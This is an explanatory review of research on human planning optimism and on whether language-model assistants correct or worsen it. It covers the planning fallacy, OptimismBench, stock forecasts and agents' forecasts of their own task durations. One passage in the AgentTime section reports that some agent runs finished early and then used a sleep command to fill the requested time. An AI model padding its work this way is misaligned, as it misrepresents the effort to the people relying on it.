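# Do AI planning assistants reduce or amplify human optimism in project and risk estimates?

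## How people misjudge time, cost and risk

People who plan a project usually expect it to take less time, cost less and run into fewer problems than it does. Psychologists have studied this optimism since the 1970s, in tasks as small as a student's computer assignment, and infrastructure researchers have measured it in railway, tunnel and road projects. Planners can now also get advice from an AI planning assistant, which is a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude) used to draft a plan or to estimate its duration, cost, chance of success or risks.

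Suppose a manager gives a chatbot her plan to move her company's payroll to new software in six months and asks whether that is realistic. The answer could make her estimate more accurate, since the model has no stake in the project and its training text includes accounts of many projects that ran late. But it could also mislead her, because the model has little information beyond her plan, her question already contains a number, and developers train such models partly to produce answers that people like. Few studies have followed AI-assisted project plans through to a recorded outcome, so most of the evidence on how such advice affects estimates comes from related research on software effort, forecasting, new ventures and stock prices. Interpreting that evidence requires knowing how far off people's estimates are without any help.

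### The planning fallacy

The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate the time, cost or risk of one's own project despite knowing that similar projects overran. The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky described it in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), observing that scientists and writers underestimate how long a project will take even when they have missed their own schedules many times before. They allowed that wishful thinking is sometimes to blame, but pointed out that the error is also frequent where people are penalized for underestimating.

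Their explanation is about which evidence the planner uses. Someone who takes the inside view works from the details of the project, such as its tasks, staff and likely obstacles. Someone who takes the outside view asks how long similar projects have usually taken. The inside view goes wrong partly because planners overlook how small risks combine. A builder finishes on time only if no delivery is late, no workers strike and the weather stays good. Each setback is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be high. If the payroll project faces ten independent setbacks, each with a 10% chance, the chance of avoiding all ten is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. A planner who estimates each risk correctly but dismisses it as small will still face at least one setback about two times in three.

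In 2003, Dan Lovallo and Kahneman widened the idea to cover costs and risks as well as time, and added the overestimation of benefits, according to Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006). They illustrated it with a team, including Kahneman, that set out to write a school curriculum in Israel. Each member wrote down how long the work would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had fared. He recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had taken less than seven years. Although he already knew this, his own estimate had been in the same range as everyone else's. The team carried on and finished eight years later. The details of the story are uncertain. *Eliminating Over-Confidence in Software Development Effort Estimates*, by Jørgensen and Moløkken, quotes an older account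 with estimates of up to three years and completion times of five to nine years.

A planner can combine the two views. Kahneman and Tversky proposed starting from the average of similar cases and moving towards one's own intuitive estimate only as far as past predictions have proved reliable:

estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between predictions and outcomes. Kahneman and Tversky give the example of a publisher who expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when similar books sell 4,000 on average. If ρ is 0.6, the corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000, or 8,800. If the publisher's impressions had no predictive value, ρ would be zero and the best forecast would be the average, 4,000. Kahneman and Tversky proposed this procedure, which nobody had yet tested systematically. Reference class forecasting, which corrects an estimate using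 the recorded overruns of similar past projects, grew out of it.

### Evidence from theses and railways

In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross telephoned 37 Canadian psychology students who were close to finishing an honours thesis and asked when they would submit it. On average the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5. Fewer than a third finished by their predicted date. The averages leave out four students who had still not submitted two semesters later, so the real gap was wider. The researchers also asked the students when they would submit if everything went as badly as it could. Those predictions averaged 48.6 days, and just over half the students took longer than they had predicted for this worst case.

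Students who predicted later finish dates did tend to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual dates. Their pessimistic dates were much less biased than their best estimates but no more accurate, missing by an average of 23.2 days, early or late, against 22.6 for the best estimates. Buehler and colleagues found this pattern repeatedly. In a later experiment, students who had to connect their past experience with the task ahead were no longer optimistic on average, but their predictions came no closer to the actual dates. Some had become too pessimistic, which offset the predictions of others who were still too optimistic.

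Knowing their own record evidently does not stop people from making optimistic predictions. Jørgensen and Moløkken recount a study of Canadians who were due a tax refund and usually filed about two weeks before the deadline. They predicted that they would file a month before the deadline that year, but again filed about two weeks before it.

Flyvbjerg (2021), in *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, objects that the experimental evidence on these biases comes mostly from simple laboratory work with students, which is far removed from building a railway. In his 2006 paper, he reported that roads cost on average 20.4% more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 33.8% more and railways 44.7% more, with no improvement over 70 years of data. These overruns reflect both honest optimism and what Flyvbjerg calls strategic misrepresentation, in which promoters understate costs on purpose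 because nobody would approve the true figure. He and Kahneman debated the two explanations and eventually agreed that both causes operate. Honest optimism dominates where stakes and political pressure are low, and deliberate understatement is likely to dominate where they are high. An AI assistant might correct honest optimism, but it can do little about deliberate understatement because the promoter already knows the real cost.

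### The view of an observer

The manager's chatbot is roughly in the position of an observer, since it will not carry out the payroll project. Buehler and colleagues also tested observers. Each of 123 undergraduates read about one student from an earlier experiment who had a computer assignment to finish, then predicted when that student would finish it. Every observer saw the deadline and the student's own prediction. Some also read the student's plans, some read the student's account of past completion times, and some read both.

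The students had predicted 5.5 days, the observers predicted 8.5, and the work took 6.8. The observers overestimated by slightly more than the students had underestimated, and they were no more accurate. Their notes explain part of the difference. Almost half of the observers mentioned the student's past record, compared with only 2.4% of the students, and observers mentioned possible obstacles about four times as often. The group closest to the chatbot's situation, which read the student's plans but nothing about past performance, still predicted 8.0 days.

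This result does not show that outsiders generally guess too long. The students happened to finish this assignment much faster than they remembered finishing earlier ones, so anyone who relied on their record was likely to overestimate. Buehler and colleagues expect observers to underestimate when a task finishes later than usual. The observers are also only loosely comparable to a chatbot, because they never spoke to the person whose work they were judging. A language model replies directly to the planner and may show sycophancy, a tendency to agree with, flatter or argue for what the user already thinks.

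### Anchoring and overconfidence

The six months in the manager's question can bias the estimate through anchoring, the pull of a number already mentioned on a later estimate. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009), in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, describe the classic experiment, in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median answer was 25% among those who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. A figure from a plan is more credible than one from a wheel, so it is probably a stronger anchor. Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that planners start from the plan, add a reserve for surprises and almost never add enough. Çalıklı and Alhamed, in *Impact of Request Formats on Effort Estimation*, count anchoring among the leading causes of underestimates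 in software work.

Optimism concerns whether an estimate is too favorable, while overconfidence means being surer of it than results justify. A manager who is "95% sure" of her deadlines but meets 60% of them overstates her chance of being right. One who promises "five to seven months" and regularly lands outside that range has made it too narrow. Researchers also call people overconfident when they rank themselves too high, as did the college entrants in Flyvbjerg's 2006 paper who expected, on average, to do better than 84% of their peers.

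Narrow ranges are the best documented of these. When people give a range they are 98% sure of, the true value should fall outside it 2% of the time, but Kahneman and Tversky report that it typically does so more than 25% of the time. They attribute this partly to anchoring, since people start from a best guess and set both ends too close to it, and partly to an unstated assumption that conditions will stay normal. Weather forecasters, who predict the same kind of thing every day and learn the result the next day, were an exception.

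Software developers seldom get such feedback. In *Better Sure than Safe?*, Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken examined more than 100 commercial projects and found only three with both an estimated range for each activity and a usable record of the hours spent. The developers on those three had given minimum and maximum values that were meant to be very unlikely to miss the actual effort, but it fell within the range for only 33%, 44% and 21% of the activities. The total effort was still within 15%, 6% and 13% of the estimates, so the developers were roughly right about the size of each project but far too confident in the precision of their estimates for individual activities.

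In a second study by the same researchers, the two errors appeared together. Twenty professionals estimated a project that had taken about 2,400 hours. All twenty best guesses were too low, and only two of the twenty 90% ranges reached the true figure, both from managers who dealt with clients and contracts. None of the project managers or programmers, who knew most about the technical work, gave a wide enough range. Jørgensen and colleagues suspect that the inside view is the cause, because a detailed list of tasks leaves out whatever its author forgot. The study covered one project and had five people in each role, so this evidence is only suggestive.

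Planners' ranges may be too narrow partly because planners ignore the confidence level they are given. When the researchers asked four groups of students for ranges at 50%, 75%, 90% and 99% confidence, the typical widths were almost identical. Planners also have a social reason to keep ranges narrow, as one developer told the researchers that a very wide range would look like incompetence. Practice with feedback helps somewhat. Jørgensen and Moløkken describe professionals who learned the actual effort after each task, and whose 90% ranges contained 64% of outcomes on their first ten tasks and 81% on their last ten.

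### Measures and the test

Bias, accuracy and confidence can move independently, so they need different measures.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Signed error | Estimate minus outcome | A six-month plan takes nine months: −3 months |
| Ratio of actual to estimated duration | Outcome divided by estimate | 9 ÷ 6 = 1.5 |
| Hit rate of a stated range | Share of ranges that contain the outcome | 68 ranges out of 100 do: 68%, too low if the planner claimed 90% |
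| Calibration | Agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen | Of 100 plans with a stated 80% chance of finishing on time, 80 do |
| Brier score | Mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1; lower is better | An 80% forecast of success scores 0.04 if the project succeeds and 0.64 if it fails |

A negative signed error means optimism in an estimate of time or cost, while a positive one means optimism in an estimate of the chance of success. Signed errors also cancel when averaged. If one six-month plan takes three months and another takes nine, the average signed error is zero, although both estimates were off by three months. Measuring accuracy therefore requires the size of each error without its sign.

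Calibration is a similarly incomplete measure of forecasting skill. If 60% of projects in some class run late, a forecaster who gives each one a 60% chance of running late is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell a good plan from a bad one. The Brier score reflects this weakness, since these forecasts would score 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

An AI assistant reduces optimism if a person's final estimate is less biased with its advice than without it, and amplifies optimism if the final estimate is more optimistic. Measuring this requires the person's estimates as well as the model's forecast, because a manager may ignore a realistic forecast, and an optimistic forecast can still help if her own was more optimistic. It also requires an average over many estimates, because luck affects the outcome of every project.

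Suppose the manager would have estimated six months on her own, and the project takes nine. If she says seven after consulting the chatbot, she is less optimistic and more accurate. If she says thirteen, she is no longer optimistic, but her error has grown from three months to four. If she still says six but is now 90% sure instead of 60%, the advice has done harm that would not show up in a comparison of the two estimates.

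## Whether language models expect outcomes that are too good

Comparing a chatbot's forecasts with what happens can directly test whether its estimates are too favorable, but for projects this can take months or years. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) tried a quicker method that doesn't require outcomes. They asked models about the same event in two opposite ways and checked whether the answers agreed.

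### The OptimismBench test

Cho and Koshiyama wrote 60 short scenarios, ten each about everyday life, study, health habits, business, public policy and projects at work. In one, the owner of a neighborhood clothing store is deciding whether to sell online. The owner has basic computer skills but has never run an online store, and a few regular customers have asked about ordering online. The scenarios give no base rate (the share of similar cases that succeed), and any estimate from 20% to 80% would be reasonable. Each of 16 models from eight developers estimated the chance of success and, in a separate query, the chance of failure. Most models answered every question ten times.

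One of the two must happen, so the answers should add up to 100. Cho and Koshiyama score the discrepancy as follows, with both probabilities in percent:

Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

If a model gives the online store a 70% chance of success and a 45% chance of failure, the second answer implies a 55% chance of success. Skew is then 70 − 55, or +15. Cho and Koshiyama call a model optimistic if its average Skew is positive and pessimistic if it is negative.

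By this measure, 14 of the 16 models were optimistic. Their scores ran from +4.2 for Google's Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash, from the Chinese developer Zhipu. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored +10.0. The two pessimistic models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, at −5.1, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, at −7.7. Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored +6.1. The ten work scenarios, such as delivering a client report or launching a product, are the closest to the payroll project. GPT-5.4 had its highest score on these, +13.7, while Sonnet scored −5.7. The language of the question affected the scores much less than the choice of model.

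The details in the scenario mattered more than either. Cho and Koshiyama added one sentence to each scenario, either encouraging (the founder has ten years of experience in the industry) or discouraging (the founder has never run a startup). GPT-5.4's estimates for the two versions differed by 20.5 points, and Sonnet's by 25.8. Some difference is reasonable, since a founder's experience is evidence about how the startup will do. But no model's Skew was that large, so what the manager mentions about her project could affect the answer more than which chatbot she asks.

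As a control, Cho and Koshiyama included 15 questions that stated the base rate or let the model calculate it, such as the chance of admission to a program that accepts 25% of applicants. Every model gave the right figure, and Skew was zero. They conclude that the distortion appears only when a model has to come up with a probability for itself. That is encouraging for anyone who plans to give a chatbot the record of past projects, but the control was very easy, since the models only had to repeat a number or do simple arithmetic. If the manager knew that 30% of payroll migrations finish on time, she would still have to judge whether hers is better or worse than most, and the control did not test that step.

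### Optimism or overstatement

Removing the brackets from the formula shows a problem with the measure:

Skew = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

The two probabilities now play the same role. A model that expects success (80% for success, 40% for failure) and a model that expects failure (40% for success, 80% for failure) both score +20. A positive Skew therefore means that a model overstates whichever outcome the question names, which does not by itself show optimism. Cho and Koshiyama open their paper with a model that gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. Its Skew is −15, which counts as pessimistic, although most readers would call the model hopeful.

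Cho and Koshiyama also published the two averages separately for six models, from a smaller set of runs. The last column below averages P(success) with 100 − P(failure), which cancels any tendency to inflate both answers equally.

| Model | Average P(success) | Average P(failure) | Skew | Combined chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | 49.4 |
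| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | 46.7 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | 51.3 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | 46.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | 47.3 |

GPT-5.4, Haiku and Gemini Pro rated failure as more likely than success, yet all three count as optimists. Sonnet has the lowest Skew of all 16 models, but its combined chance of success is about the same as Haiku's and Gemini Pro's. On this evidence, the "pessimistic" Sonnet gives lower numbers whether the question asks about success or failure, and does not expect worse outcomes than those two "optimistic" models.

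The combined figure doesn't measure optimism either, because the scenarios are invented and have no outcomes. All six models' figures would be too pessimistic if 65% of such ventures succeeded in reality, and too optimistic if 35% did. Cho and Koshiyama's division of Skew into a good side and a bad side has the same problem, because they subtract 50 from each average and 50% is only the middle of the scale. They conclude that Sonnet underestimates opportunities but is nearly accurate about risks, since its 48.9% for failure is close to 50%. If 60% of the scenarios would turn out well, however, the accurate figure for failure is 40%, and Sonnet's is about nine points too high. Cho and Koshiyama themselves attribute GPT-5.4-mini's positive score to inflation of both answers and not to optimism, though they still count it among the fourteen.

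Studies of yes/no questions suggest that a tendency to favour one answer regardless of the question could produce such scores. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models tend to agree regardless of content, as people often do in surveys, and found that they leaned towards "no". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some models strongly favour "yes" and others "no". Neither study asked for percentages, so the link to Skew is a conjecture. However, a tendency that differs between models would give some models positive scores and others negative scores, which is the pattern OptimismBench found.

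The formula also makes it hard to tell how well a warning worked. Cho and Koshiyama told GPT-5.4 that AI systems are often too optimistic and asked it to correct for this. Its average estimate fell by 3.6 points, which they describe as about a third of its Skew of +10. But Skew adds two answers together, so the published average does not show how much of the Skew the warning removed. If the answers to both questions fell by 3.6 points, Skew fell by 7.2, or nearly three quarters. If the answers about failure rose, Skew fell by less, or not at all.

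Cho and Koshiyama note that they had no human baseline, so it is unknown whether people would score higher or lower on the same questions. They also note that the sign of the score can reverse with the task. In a pilot with seven models and ten scenarios, they asked how strongly the model would recommend an action and, separately, how strongly it would recommend not acting. Six of the seven models scored between −13 and −70, which Cho and Koshiyama interpret as caution. But the score again adds two answers, so GPT-5.4's −37 means only that its support for each option was weak and the two ratings added up to 63 rather than 100.

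They also argue that sycophancy cannot explain the results, because the estimates hardly changed when the scenario was about "you" or "a close friend" instead of a stranger. But unlike the manager's question, none of those versions included a user's forecast that the model could agree with.

OptimismBench does show that many models give inconsistent answers to opposite questions, and that the size and direction of the inconsistency are fairly stable for each model. The manager can check for this by asking in one chat for the chance of finishing within six months, and in a fresh chat for the chance of taking longer. The two answers should add up to 100%, so if they add up to 120%, at least one of them is wrong.

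### Stock forecasts with known outcomes

Stock returns provide a better test because each forecast can soon be checked against the outcome. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o up to ten years of monthly returns for one unnamed stock at a time and asked it to forecast the next month's return. They drew 500 cases at random from 1926 to 2023 and got usable answers for 485. GPT-4o's forecasts averaged 2.0%, while the stocks returned an average of 1.12% that month. Their average monthly return over the period in the prompt was 1.38%.

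Monthly returns vary so much that the gap between forecast and outcome could be chance in a sample this small (p = 0.11). But the gap between the forecast and the historical average is statistically significant, and Chen, Green and colleagues say that an earlier run with 10,000 prompts also showed a highly significant gap between forecast and outcome. Less than 1% of the forecasts were negative, and the excess was largest for the stocks with the weakest records. GPT-4o's mean forecast for the average monthly return over the next ten years was 4.11%, which compounds to more than 60% a year.

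This is the best evidence here that a language model can expect outcomes that are too good. GPT-4o's prompt included base-rate data, up to 120 past results for the same stock, and it still forecast 0.6 points more than their average. Stating the answer removed the distortion in OptimismBench, but supplying the data needed to work out the answer did not remove it here. A list of past projects and their durations is more like the stock data than like a stated answer.

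The direction of the error depended on how the data was presented. When Chen, Green and colleagues replaced the numbers with a bar chart of the past year's returns, GPT-4o again forecast more than the historical average. When they used a line chart of prices, it forecast significantly less. GPT-4o also gave ranges that were meant to contain 80% of outcomes but contained 69%. Most of the misses were returns above the range, so although its forecasts were too high on average, GPT-4o underestimated how often a stock does extremely well. In an earlier survey, finance chiefs' 80% ranges for the stock market contained only 36% of outcomes.

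A second bias, extrapolation, may matter more for a project already under way. Chen, Green and colleagues had GPT-4o redo 1,283 past contests in which people had ranked ten stocks by their expected return over the coming week. Given 12 weeks of returns, GPT-4o put more than ten times as much weight on the latest week as on the week before, compared with about three times in the human rankings. Stocks that had just done well tended to fall back, so the extrapolation pushed the rankings in the wrong direction. The result was very similar when the researchers relabeled the same numbers as changes in cash flow, which suggests that the bias is not specific to stocks. If it carried over to projects, forecasts would be too favorable when a manager described two good weeks and too gloomy after two bad ones.

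Instructions did little to correct GPT-4o's biases. Chen, Green and colleagues tried asking it to reason step by step, to apply a statistical model and to avoid human biases, and also tried giving it a summary of the relevant research. The summary reduced the weight on the most recent month by about a third when GPT-4o forecast the direction of the whole market, but none of the four approaches reduced the optimism. With them, the return forecasts were 0.56 to 0.87 points above the historical average, compared with about 0.6 without them. GPT-4o could name and define these biases when asked, but that was evidently not enough to prevent them. According to Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases*, a summary of a talk that Green gave in January 2026, correcting them effectively probably requires further training of the model.

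The researchers found similar extrapolation in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o1-preview, but the inflated return forecasts come only from GPT-4o, now an old model. In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) collected live daily recommendations from newer Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models on 24 large US stocks, mostly in technology, between February and November 2026. When all three gave a recommendation on the same stock, they all recommended buying it in 97.0% of cases in calm markets and 95.6% of cases after the market had fallen.

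Two details make this weaker evidence of optimism than it seems. Zhang did not count Hold as a call, which leaves out the models' lukewarm answers. And a unanimous Buy was right seven to nine percentage points more often than these stocks rose in general, so the models' Buy calls were not indiscriminate. The more useful finding for planners is that the three models nearly always gave the same answer, so they were almost always right or wrong together. Zhang calculated that they were equivalent to 1.03 independent advisers. If chatbots are as alike when they judge projects, the manager would gain little by asking three of them.

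In at least one setting, a model was slightly less optimistic than the people it imitated. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (Graham, Harvey and Jha, 2026) had GPT-5.4 play the finance chief of a particular company on a particular date and rate its optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100. Across 6,075 survey responses from 2002 to 2025, the model averaged 56.6 and the real executives 60.1. This contrasts with GPT-5.4's result on Skew, where it is clearly optimistic. However, the prompt often included the executive's earlier answers, and the study compared the model's ratings with executives' stated opinions, not with how the economy performed. Neither this study nor the stock studies measured what executives forecast after reading a model's answer.

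### Learning from good and bad news

Older research looked for optimism in how a model learns. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, had Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic model, choose repeatedly between pairs of slot machines that paid 50 cents or nothing. They then fitted a standard learning rule to its choices:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (payout − old estimate)

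The learning rate α is the fraction of the gap between the expected and actual payout that the model closes when it updates its estimate. The best fit had α = 0.87 when a machine paid more than expected and 0.10 when it paid less. Suppose the model expects 25 cents from a machine that pays either 50 cents or nothing. A win would raise its estimate to about 47 cents, while a loss would lower it only to 22.5 cents. People show a similar but weaker asymmetry in the same task.

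A planner who learned this way would remember the projects that went well and discount the ones that did not. But the effect depended on the model's role. It reversed for the machine the model had not chosen and disappeared when the prompt described someone else playing. A chatbot that comments on the manager's project is closer to that last case. Schubert and colleagues also trained small networks purely to win as much as possible in these games. These networks developed the same asymmetry, so it may be a good strategy rather than an error. The apparent bias may also come from the analysis. *Bias or Optimality?* (2025) reports that a learner that treats wins and losses alike, but adjusts less and less as it gains experience, can look biased when researchers fit constant learning rates to its choices.

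A more recent medical study found the opposite asymmetry. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, gave Alibaba's Qwen3-8B the records of intensive-care patients and asked for the risk that each would need a ventilator within 24 hours. They then altered the breathing measurements. Strong signs of deterioration raised the estimate by 45 points, while equally strong signs of recovery lowered it by 26. Part of the difference arose because the estimates had more room to rise than to fall. After they corrected for this, the model still reacted more to bad news when the evidence was moderate or strong, and slightly more to good news when it was weak. But Zeng and Zhang asked only about the bad outcome. As with Skew, a model that raises its estimate of whatever event the question names more readily than it lowers it would give much the same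 result. Together, the two studies give no reason to expect that models generally learn more from good news than from bad.

### Proposed causes

Chen, Green and colleagues attribute the stock-return biases to training text. Models learn from human writing, which includes hopeful forecasts and advice to follow trends, so they may reproduce both. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by changing the training text, and some of their results fit it poorly. Seeing a chart of returns instead of prices makes people less optimistic, but it made GPT-4o more optimistic. In the ranking contests, people gave more weight to recent losses than to recent gains, while GPT-4o gave more weight to recent gains.

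The other possible cause is post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, partly by rewarding answers that people or graders prefer. If graders prefer encouraging answers, a model could learn to overestimate the chance of good outcomes. Cho and Koshiyama compared 11 models before and after post-training. Skew fell in all five models from Alibaba's Qwen family, by 5.6 to 16.2 points, and rose in all four from Meta's Llama family, by 15.2 to 40.9 points. It rose by 53.5 points in a small Google model, Gemma-2-2b, and fell by 2.8 points in a Mistral model, though only 11% of the Mistral model's answers before post-training were usable.

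Since each pair shares the same design and initial training, post-training very likely caused most of these shifts. The comparison is also evidence that training text isn't the whole explanation, because before post-training six of the models had a positive Skew and five a negative one. The reason the families moved in opposite directions is much less certain. Cho and Koshiyama hypothesize that Meta's rewards favored helpfulness while Alibaba's favored truthfulness, but the two companies' methods differ in many other ways. Post-training may also have taught the Llama models to affirm whatever a question proposes, which would raise their Skew without making them more optimistic about success.

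In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2025) compared a language model's judgments with real stock returns. They had Google's Gemma-2-9B classify company news as good or bad, and used a tool that separates the model's internal activity into features that each correspond roughly to a concept. When they turned down a feature for positive sentiment, the model classified fewer items as good, and larger stock gains followed the items that remained. A trading strategy based on the classifications also earned slightly more for its risk. At least some of the original positive classifications were therefore too generous. The researchers link this optimism to post-training based on earlier work, but they did not compare the model with the version that existed before post-training.

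They also tried telling the model to be "less optimistic". Its classifications changed abruptly, and the strategy did much worse than it had without the instruction. Of the two remedies, the manager can use only an instruction like this, because she cannot adjust a chatbot's internal features.

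## How language models estimate the duration and effort of work

Stock forecasts and invented scenarios are only indirect evidence about schedules. Several researchers have asked language models about time and effort directly, but they tested different abilities, and a model can be good at one and poor at another. A model may fail to lengthen an estimate after reading that similar projects ran late. It may also misjudge how long its own work will take, or how long a person would need for the same work. These abilities all matter for the payroll project because the manager may give some tasks to her staff and others to an AI agent, a model that works through a task by itself with tools such as a browser or code editor.

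### Updating on past overruns

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for 30 human biases, including the planning fallacy. They wrote 1,000 test cases for each bias, set in 200 management scenarios. In the planning-fallacy test, the model chooses what percentage of time a project needs, from 0% to 100% in 10-point steps. In a separate query, it gets the same task plus a figure for how far similar projects overran. The model counts as biased if its second answer is not sufficiently higher than its first.

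Suppose a model sets aside 40% of the available time and is then given data showing that similar projects took 25% longer than planned. A proportional correction would raise its estimate to 50%. If the estimate stays at 40%, it does not account for those overruns.

Most models seem to have made some use of the record. Averaged over the 20 models, the planning fallacy ranked 26th of the 30 biases. On a scale from −1 to 1, GPT-4o scored within 0.16 of zero on the planning fallacy, compared with 0.60 on anchoring. However, errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, and Malberg and colleagues report that each of the 30 biases appeared in at least some models. All the models date from 2024.

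The test measures insufficient updating, which is different from underestimating. Malberg and colleagues considered it infeasible to use real completion times, so the test does not show how long any project would take. A model that answers 90% both times fails even if it allowed far too much time, while one that goes from 10% to 20% may pass even if the project needs 60%. The answer options are also 10 points apart, which is too coarse for small corrections. After a first answer of 30% and a reported overrun of 10%, the right answer would be 33%, but the nearest option is still 30%.

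The test is also easier than the situation in which people commit the planning fallacy, because the prompt included the overrun. The curriculum expert on Kahneman's team had to think of it himself and did not. A good score therefore suggests that a chatbot will respond to the manager's records if she supplies them, but not that it will account for overruns unprompted.

The same study's test of the illusion of control comes closer to measuring optimism because it has a reference answer. The model is told that a business activity usually succeeds half the time, then estimates its own chance of success if it supervised the activity. Any answer above 50% counts as biased, and this bias ranked 14th. But most versions added a detail, such as the model's close familiarity with the activity or deep involvement in it, and some of these details could reasonably justify an answer above 50%.

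### How long an agent's own work takes

Unlike most people, the larger language models tend to overestimate how long their own work will take, which makes their error pessimistic.

Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four models to estimate in seconds how long they would need for each of 68 short tasks, then timed them. The tasks ranged from a one-line program to a text-search engine. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the actual duration, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. The overestimate of four to seven times given in the paper's summary describes only these two models. The two small open models underestimated, with median estimates of 0.78 times the actual duration for Qwen3-8B and 0.55 times for OLMo3-7B. Their estimates had no significant correlation with the actual times, while GPT-5's had a correlation of 0.55. OLMo3-7B overestimated easy tasks by about 80%, but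 its estimates for the hardest tasks were only 39% of the actual time.

Garikaparthi also asked the models which of two tasks would take longer. They were almost always right on randomly chosen pairs, so Garikaparthi selected 26 pairs that were harder to compare. On these, the models scored between 46% and 58%, about as well as guessing. In 11 of the 26 pairs, the task that looked harder finished sooner. For example, a programming task labeled "hard" took 9.4 seconds, while a logic puzzle labeled "medium" took 10.1. GPT-5 correctly picked the longer task in only 2 of the 11 pairs, and Garikaparthi concludes that it judged duration by apparent difficulty.

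The evidence for this conclusion is weak. A single model that guessed would score this badly about 3% of the time, but at least one of four guessing models would do so about 12% of the time. The other three models scored close to 50%. The failure also matters little to a planner who needs to tell an hour's work from a day's, because the gaps were as small as 0.7 seconds.

Newer agents, tested on longer tasks, made smaller errors, mostly in the same direction. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) assembled 222 tasks in areas such as programming, web research, document editing and automated research. It tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. Claude Code and Codex let a model run commands and edit files. Each agent forecast how many minutes it would need for a task, then did the task in a separate session with no time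 limit.

| Agent | Median forecast | Median runtime | Forecasts that were too long | Average forecast ÷ runtime | Typical error, in either direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 15 min | 13 min | 63% | 1.3 | 2.6× |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 min | 10 min | 66% | 1.4 | 2.9× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 min | 6 min | 83% | 3 | 3.8× |

The last two columns show bias and accuracy separately. Fable's forecasts were only about 30% too long on average, yet a typical one was off by a factor of 2.6. A manager who divided all of Fable's forecasts by 1.3 would remove the average bias but still have poor estimates for individual tasks.

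Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also checked whether longer tasks got longer forecasts, by fitting this line:

log(forecast) = α + β × log(runtime)

A β of 1 means that forecasts grow in proportion to runtimes, and a β of 0 means that the agent gives much the same forecast for every task. The estimates were 0.89 for both Fable and Sol and 1.12 for Astra. At 0.89, a task that takes ten times as long gets a forecast about 7.8 times as long. The agents therefore distinguish short from long tasks reasonably well, at least when the differences are large. In an earlier study by the same researchers, which used a single set of programming tasks, forecasts bunched more closely around a common value.

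The two papers tested tasks of different lengths, so the drop from errors of about a factor of six with GPT-5 to much smaller ones with Fable may not reflect progress. Garikaparthi's single-step tasks took between 1 and 90 seconds, while the agents in the other paper typically worked for minutes. In six multi-step tasks that are more comparable, Garikaparthi still found estimates off by a factor of five to ten.

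The manager could also skip the forecast and tell the agent how long to work. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested this with requests ranging from about a minute to 60 hours. Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, Sol in 39% and Fable in only 4%. Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, regardless of the request. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, the agent appeared to finish and then used a sleep command to wait. Each task's longest request was typically 16 times its shortest, but the extra time improved the result on only about a quarter of tasks. If the manager asks an agent for a forecast and then tells it to work for that long, the forecast may come true even if the task needed much less time.

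### Why agents misjudge their own speed

Garikaparthi attributes the errors to the information available to a model. Its training text contains many statements about how long work takes people, and the software around it can supply the current time. But while it writes an answer, the model has no direct information about its own speed or the time that has passed. The same short piece of code might take 4 seconds to generate on a data-center chip and 20 seconds on a home computer. A model that relies on human durations would therefore estimate minutes for work it finishes in seconds.

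One experiment with the newer agents supports the part about speed. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko took 23 finished tasks and asked each agent how long it had needed. When Sol could see the record of its session, it was typically off by a factor of only 1.07. When the researchers removed timestamps and other clues to time from the record, the factor rose to 5.4 for Sol and about 2.6 for Fable and Astra. Much of the increase for Sol and Astra came from short science questions. Without these questions, the three agents were typically off by a factor of 1.4 to 2.0, still well above Sol's 1.07. The agents evidently relied on clock readings and had little other way to judge the time.

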